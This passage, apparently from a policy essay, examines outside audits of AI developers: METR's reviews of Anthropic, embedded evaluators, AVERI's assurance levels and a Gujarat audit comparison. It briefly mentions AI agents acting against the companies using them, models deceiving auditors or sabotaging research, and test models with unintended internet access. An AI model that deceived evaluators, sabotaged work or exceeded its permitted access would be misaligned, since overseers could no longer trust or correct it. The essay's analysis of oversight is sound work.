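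In practice OpenAI uses outsiders frequently, often before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in advance and published its own report on GPT-5.5. This timing is better than what Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports provide for. But most of this work tests the model, while METR's reviews of Anthropic also tested the company's argument for going ahead. A risk officer needs both, since a model can pass a well-run test that measures the wrong thing.

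SecureBio's published terms are a useful guide to what a careful evaluator can demand. It sometimes asks developers to cover its costs, but never lets payment depend on the result. Developers may point out confidential information before publication, but can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions secret so that it can detect a model that has merely learned the others. These rules deal with the crudest forms of pressure, but they can't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time.

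METR has tried to reduce its dependence on any single company by examining several together. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents might act against the company using them. According to the report, each company could decide which of its private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. A company that withdrew from a joint exercise like this would be more conspicuous than one that quietly stopped hiring an evaluator.

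### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model. Apollo, an AI evaluation company that used to be a nonprofit, wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument seems right. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic discovered only in a later review that models in one of its evaluations had had unintended internet access 141,006 times.

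In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators employee-like access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The team's six members have company computers and office space, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic can no longer veto publication of the risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). These terms are better than those METR accepted in the spring.

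Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would prefer its customers to think well of Claude.

OpenAI followed more cautiously, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the access fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer. METR may also find OpenAI's staff guarded after the October dismissals.

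Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

The point about authority is correct, and authority is the main difference between METR and a bank examiner. The point about independence is less convincing after METR published its May review and its November estimate that put Anthropic close to its own threshold, since an auditor that wanted only to please the company would have published neither. The point about staffing is harder to dismiss, because six people can't watch everything a company with thousands of employees does, although they may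 not need to if staff know whom to approach.

The factory audits suggest that working inside a company also carries a risk. Auditors who return to the same place tend to report less, perhaps because they come to like the people or share their assumptions. Bank supervisors rotate their examiners partly for this reason, and Anthropic and METR could do the same. They would lose some expertise, which is scarce in a field with so few evaluators.

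Auditors also have to turn their access into results that others can use. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes access from evidence. A risk officer can do more with a test that the chief executive could rerun than with an evaluator's general unease.

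### How much assurance an audit gives

Experts have supported outside audits for years. Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should commission audits of their models before release. Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked a larger group of 76 experts to rate 27 ways to reduce serious risks from general-purpose AI. Outside audits before release, risk assessments and incident reporting stood out.

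These surveys measure opinion about audits in general. An expert who favours audits might still have a low opinion of one by an evaluator that the company chose and gave only three weeks to do the work.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to make such differences visible. At level 1, auditors have limited time and limited private information, so they have to trust much of what the company tells them. At level 2, they get more access and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 involve continuous checking that should detect deliberate deception, and level 4 assurance would be strong enough to support a treaty between governments. AVERI proposed level 1 as a starting point for the industry and level 2 as the next goal for the most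 advanced developers.

METR's spring reviews probably belong around levels 1 and 2. METR drew on private documents, but its access was limited. For example, it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. The embedded team could reach a higher level if it can look for evidence it wasn't offered.

A scale like this would help a risk officer resist a weak audit. If the company had promised level 2, the officer could say exactly what the auditors hadn't seen. But a level only describes how far to trust a finding, and doesn't affect whether the company acts on it.

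### AI auditors and the Gujarat design

The table compares the two sets of rules in Gujarat with the external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Who pays? | The plant | A common pool | METR's donors; Anthropic may pay other reviewers |
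| Who re-checks the auditor? | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers | Nobody, as a rule |
| Who can act on a bad finding? | The regulator | The regulator | Anthropic's management, board and Trust |

Payment is a minor problem for METR, but its need for access to a company's models gives the company some of the influence that a fee would. An evaluator that loses access can't do its most important work, and the company can withdraw it without breaking any law. Paying evaluators from a common pool wouldn't solve this, because the money wouldn't guarantee them access.

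AI companies could cheaply improve how auditors are chosen by letting the Trust select them itself, as a board's audit committee selects the accountants. The Trust would then have a reason to reject a compliant auditor, whereas at present it can only veto the company's candidates one at a time. Choosing auditors at random makes less sense when only a few organisations are competent to do the work.

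Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. A large gap between two readings of the same chimney suggests that somebody cheated or made a mistake, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model might one day sabotage research. Even so, a second team could rerun some of the tests and re-read the same employee survey. Anthropic currently allows itself to divide a report among several reviewers by subject, which lets them cover more material but leaves each section with a single reviewer.

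The last row matters most. A plant in Gujarat that failed its audit had to worry about the regulator, but when METR found that a Risk Report didn't support its conclusion, Anthropic only had to correct the wording and put up with some embarrassment. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general might get involved if a review exposed one, but that ban doesn't cover poor arguments.

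### What a published finding can do for the risk officer

An auditor who can't stop a launch can still make it more expensive for the company to overrule a risk officer who tries to. In the earlier model of an override, suppose a two-month delay costs $2 billion, the punishment for an override is $2 billion, and the reputational loss is $0.4 billion. If the chance of punishment is 0.2, the expected cost of an override is $0.8 billion and the company goes ahead. If a published audit raises that chance to 0.9, the expected cost is $2.2 billion and the officer's veto holds. If the same delay costs $6 billion, the veto fails either way. An auditor therefore helps most when a delay is moderately expensive.

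The prospect of an audit may help an RSO more than the audit itself. An RSO who doubts a survey of 16 employees can tell the chief executive that METR will read the questions. Fixing the survey is easier than defending it in public, and the RSO doesn't have to accuse a colleague of bias. Bank risk officers cite the examiner in much the same way.

A critical review also gives the officer specific changes to demand. METR told Anthropic to add a "less than 1%" answer to its employee survey, survey more people and track direct measures of progress. An RSO could refuse to sign the next report until the company had made these changes, and a chief executive would struggle to dismiss the demands as eccentric when an outside expert had already published them. The same findings could support an investor's lawsuit if the company kept describing its testing as rigorous.

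It is harder to show that a finding has changed a decision. METR's best candidate is its November estimate, which came days before Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had already warned investors that this might happen soon, so it may well have reached the same conclusion without METR.

A favourable review can weaken the risk officer. If METR agrees that a risk is very low, a chief executive can quote the review against an officer who still wants to wait, and may leave out METR's doubts about the evidence. The officer then has to argue against both management and an outside expert.

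An RSO's best protection is making sure that outside reviewers see any objection. METR received Anthropic's internal criticism of the report for both of its 2026 reviews. An RSO who included a written dissent in that criticism could reasonably hope it would reach METR, which may publish its concerns if it protects confidential details. But Anthropic's policy does not require it to share that criticism with anyone but the board and the Trust. If it also had to send the RSO's written objections to the outside reviewer, management could still overrule the officer but would find it much harder to do so privately.
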